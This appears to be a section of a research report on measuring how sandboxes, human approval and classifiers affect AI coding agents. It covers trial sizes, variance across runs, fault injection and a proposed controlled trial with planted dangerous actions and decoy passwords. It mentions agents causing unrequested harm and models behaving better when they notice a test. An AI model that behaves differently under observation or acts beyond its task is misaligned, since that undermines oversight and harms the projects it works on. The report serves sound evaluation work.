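For working time, the formula is n = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / d², where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of task time and d is the change to detect on the same scale. The margin of error in METR's first trial implies a σ of about 0.62, which gives the last two rows of the table.

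| Change to detect | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Failures fall from 0.1% to 0.05% | About 47,000 sessions |
| Failures fall from 6.3% to 2.4% | About 425 sessions |
| Completion falls from 80% to 75% | About 1,090 tasks |
| Working time falls by 10% | About 540 tasks |
| Working time falls by 20% | About 120 tasks |

A trial can measure a limit's effect on speed with a few hundred tasks, but measuring its effect on rare failures may take nearly a hundred times as many sessions.

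Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. If the safety system flagged 1% of sessions, each arm of a trial would need 42,500 sessions to collect 425 flagged ones. Researchers would also have to review some unflagged sessions, because a limit can change which sessions the system flags.

A staggered roll-out could reach such numbers. A company with 600 developers, each running 20 agent sessions a week, produces 12,000 sessions a week. If every session were independent, the company would have the 94,000 needed for two arms in about eight weeks.

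Sessions from the same team or model tend to resemble one another. Leong found that accounting for similarity within models made the margin of error on one failure rate 4.5 times wider. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so the study's 14,294 trials were about as informative for that estimate as 700 independent ones. A roll-out would therefore need to run for longer than eight weeks, preferably with many small teams instead of a few large ones.

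The earlier figure of 3,000 clean production changes comes from a general rule for trials with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n sessions with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

### When the same agent gets different scores

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times each. The same agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some differences between limits in earlier tests are no larger. For example, agents with KAIROS finished 2.4 percentage points more tasks than the same agents without it. By itself, this is weak evidence that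 holding doubtful actions helps agents finish more work.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a significance test does not solve this problem if each system has run only once. The test can show that those two runs differed, but another pair might differ the other way. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends repeating each task and reports that even five runs make the estimates much steadier.

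Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 15.5% figure matters more to someone who leaves an agent running overnight than to someone at the keyboard, who can try again after a failure. A limit could affect one of the two five-attempt figures more than the other.

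Changes to the infrastructure running an agent can also move its coding scores by several percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). A sandbox might look harmful only because its container had too little memory. Version 4.0 of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench addresses this by first running tasks with plenty of time, memory and processing power, then setting limits that do not affect the results.

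Some benchmark tasks are faulty. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking. Faulty tasks may therefore affect a comparison between two limits less than they affect a claim about how much work an agent can finish.

### Fault injection and tests that stop working

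Researchers can also break a limit on purpose, as Jing did by removing the policy file or blocking writes to the log. A safe system should fail closed, refusing to act when its checks aren't working. This method, called fault injection, can reveal in an afternoon a weakness that might take years to appear in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often the fault will occur.

Injected faults can stop working. After a change to Jing's software, one of them silently stopped having any effect. The measured share of cases in which the system failed closed fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although the system had not become less safe. The share returned to 87.5% once Jing repaired the test.

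Other errors also produced believable but wrong numbers:

- Some test commands never reached the agent, and one script never ran, so a lack of damage did not mean that the sandbox had worked.
- The scoring program mistook ordinary text for denials because it contained certain words.
- A missing setting led to a "path not found" error.
- The program that measured delays read the whole log to find its last entry, which added to the delay it was measuring.

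A fault can also look like good security. A programming error made two kinds of request crash in Jing's system, and the system treated each crash as a refusal, so it seemed stricter. Running ordinary tasks alongside the attacks would reveal this kind of error, because the ordinary tasks would fail too.

Matching totals can be just as misleading. Jing's simulated sandbox let 7.7% of attacks succeed, and the real one let 7.6% succeed in a test. But when both handled the same commands, the five that succeeded in the simulation were not the five that succeeded in the real sandbox. A trial should therefore use the real sandbox and check the result of each action, for instance by looking for the file that the agent tried to delete. Each day, the researchers should also run one command that must succeed and one that the limit must block.

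### A trial of sandboxes and approvals

A feasible trial would test three methods of approval, each with and without a sandbox. These six combinations cover most of the arrangements that developers argue about.

| | Person approves | Classifier decides | No approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox off | Ordinary permission prompts | Similar to auto mode | Bypass mode |
| Sandbox on | Prompts inside a boundary | Classifier inside a boundary | Free work inside a boundary |

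The researchers would recruit 240 professional developers. After half a day of practice, each developer would work six half-day sessions, one under each combination, in random order. In each session, they would have a queue of tasks from real projects and could run up to four agents at once. The researchers would choose the tasks and rotate them between combinations, so developers could not hold any back.

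Turning on a sandbox usually removes many approval prompts, which would change two limits at once. So in this trial, the same kinds of action would need approval whether the sandbox was on or off. The model, instructions and computing resources would also stay the same. In sandboxed sessions, the agent would receive a clear message whenever the sandbox blocked an action.

Each session would run on a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the project, an imitation production database and decoy passwords. An agent without a sandbox could damage anything on that machine but nothing outside it. The researchers would need to test this outer boundary carefully, because when Jing first ran commands without a sandbox, two of them reached the live installation and deleted a protected file, which Jing then had to restore.

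Serious mistakes would be too rare to study by waiting for them, so twice per session the harness would replace one of the agent's proposed actions with a dangerous one. If no limit stopped the action, it would run. Some models behave better when they notice a test, but this matters less here because the researchers, not the model, choose the dangerous action. An outside group should write these actions and keep them secret from the companies that make the agent and its limits. Apollo Research similarly kept its final set of attacks secret from Anthropic.

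The trial would have three main outcomes:

- **Finished work:** the number of tasks per session that pass hidden tests and a review by someone who does not know which limits applied.
- **Repairable damage:** the share of planted actions that succeed, and the hours needed to repair the results.
- **Leaks:** the share of attempts to steal a decoy password that succeed.

The researchers would also record how long people spend on approvals and whether they give a sandboxed agent more access as they get used to it. They would include harmless requests that look risky, such as deleting an unwanted test database, to check for false denials.

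Two planted dangers per session are far more than most developers would encounter, so the researchers should not subtract the resulting repair time directly from the finished work. They could instead use the measured times to recalculate the break-even point, the rate of dangerous actions above which a limit saves time. A company could compare that rate with its own records.

### Size, length and stopping rule

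The trial would produce 1,440 sessions: 720 for each sandbox setting and 480 for each method of approval. If output varied as much as task times did in METR's first trial, the trial could detect a fall in output of about 9% from the sandbox and a difference of about 11% between two methods of approval. Output over half a day should vary less than the time for one task, so the trial may detect smaller differences. The 480 planted actions under each combination could distinguish a success rate of 10% from one of 5%, if the actions were independent.

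It would be harder to test whether a classifier slows work more inside a sandbox than outside one. Detecting an interaction between two limits takes about four times as many sessions as detecting a main effect of the same size, so this trial would find only large interactions.

With 40 developers taking part each week, the sessions would take six weeks, so the trial could use one version of the model throughout. Paying the developers METR's original rate of $150 an hour would cost about $1 million. A trial half the size would cost half as much, but could not detect falls smaller than about 12% and 15%.

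The researchers should publish the stopping rule before they begin. They would run all 1,440 sessions unless a single check after 720 showed a main result with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising by luck. Looking ten times and stopping at the first result below the usual 5% threshold would give a false positive about 19% of the time. The trial should also stop at once if an agent reaches a real system, and pause if a daily check shows that a limit or a planted action isn't working.

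### Results that would count against each view

The researchers would also need to decide in advance the largest difference in output they will treat as unimportant. Yan did not set such a margin, and so could not claim that the three designs let people finish equal amounts of necessary work. A margin of 10% would be reasonable.

The results would count against the view that limits mostly slow agents if output with the sandbox and with the classifier stayed within 10% of output without them. The whole 95% interval would have to lie inside that margin, because a wide interval around zero would show only that the trial was too small. If output with human approval also stayed within 10%, even the complaint that approval prompts slow agents down would look weak for daytime work. Half-day sessions can't measure the effect of prompts that go unanswered overnight.

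People who favour firm boundaries expect an agent working freely inside a sandbox to get more done than one working without a sandbox under ordinary permission prompts. They also expect planted dangerous actions to do less damage in the sandbox than in bypass mode. If either prediction failed, that would be evidence against their view. If the sandbox saved time only when dangerous actions were much more common than in real sessions, bypass mode would be faster on average, though the sandbox might still be worth having to prevent leaks.

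To test whether checking consequential actions helps, the sandbox must allow some of the planted actions, such as deleting the wrong records from a database the agent needs for its task. If these actions succeeded as often when a person or a classifier had to approve them as when no approval was needed, the checks would add delay without protection. If the classifier stopped many of them and people stopped few, that would count against human approval but not against checks in general. Proposals to pace the whole industry would need other evidence, because the losses their supporters fear can't be reproduced on a disposable machine.
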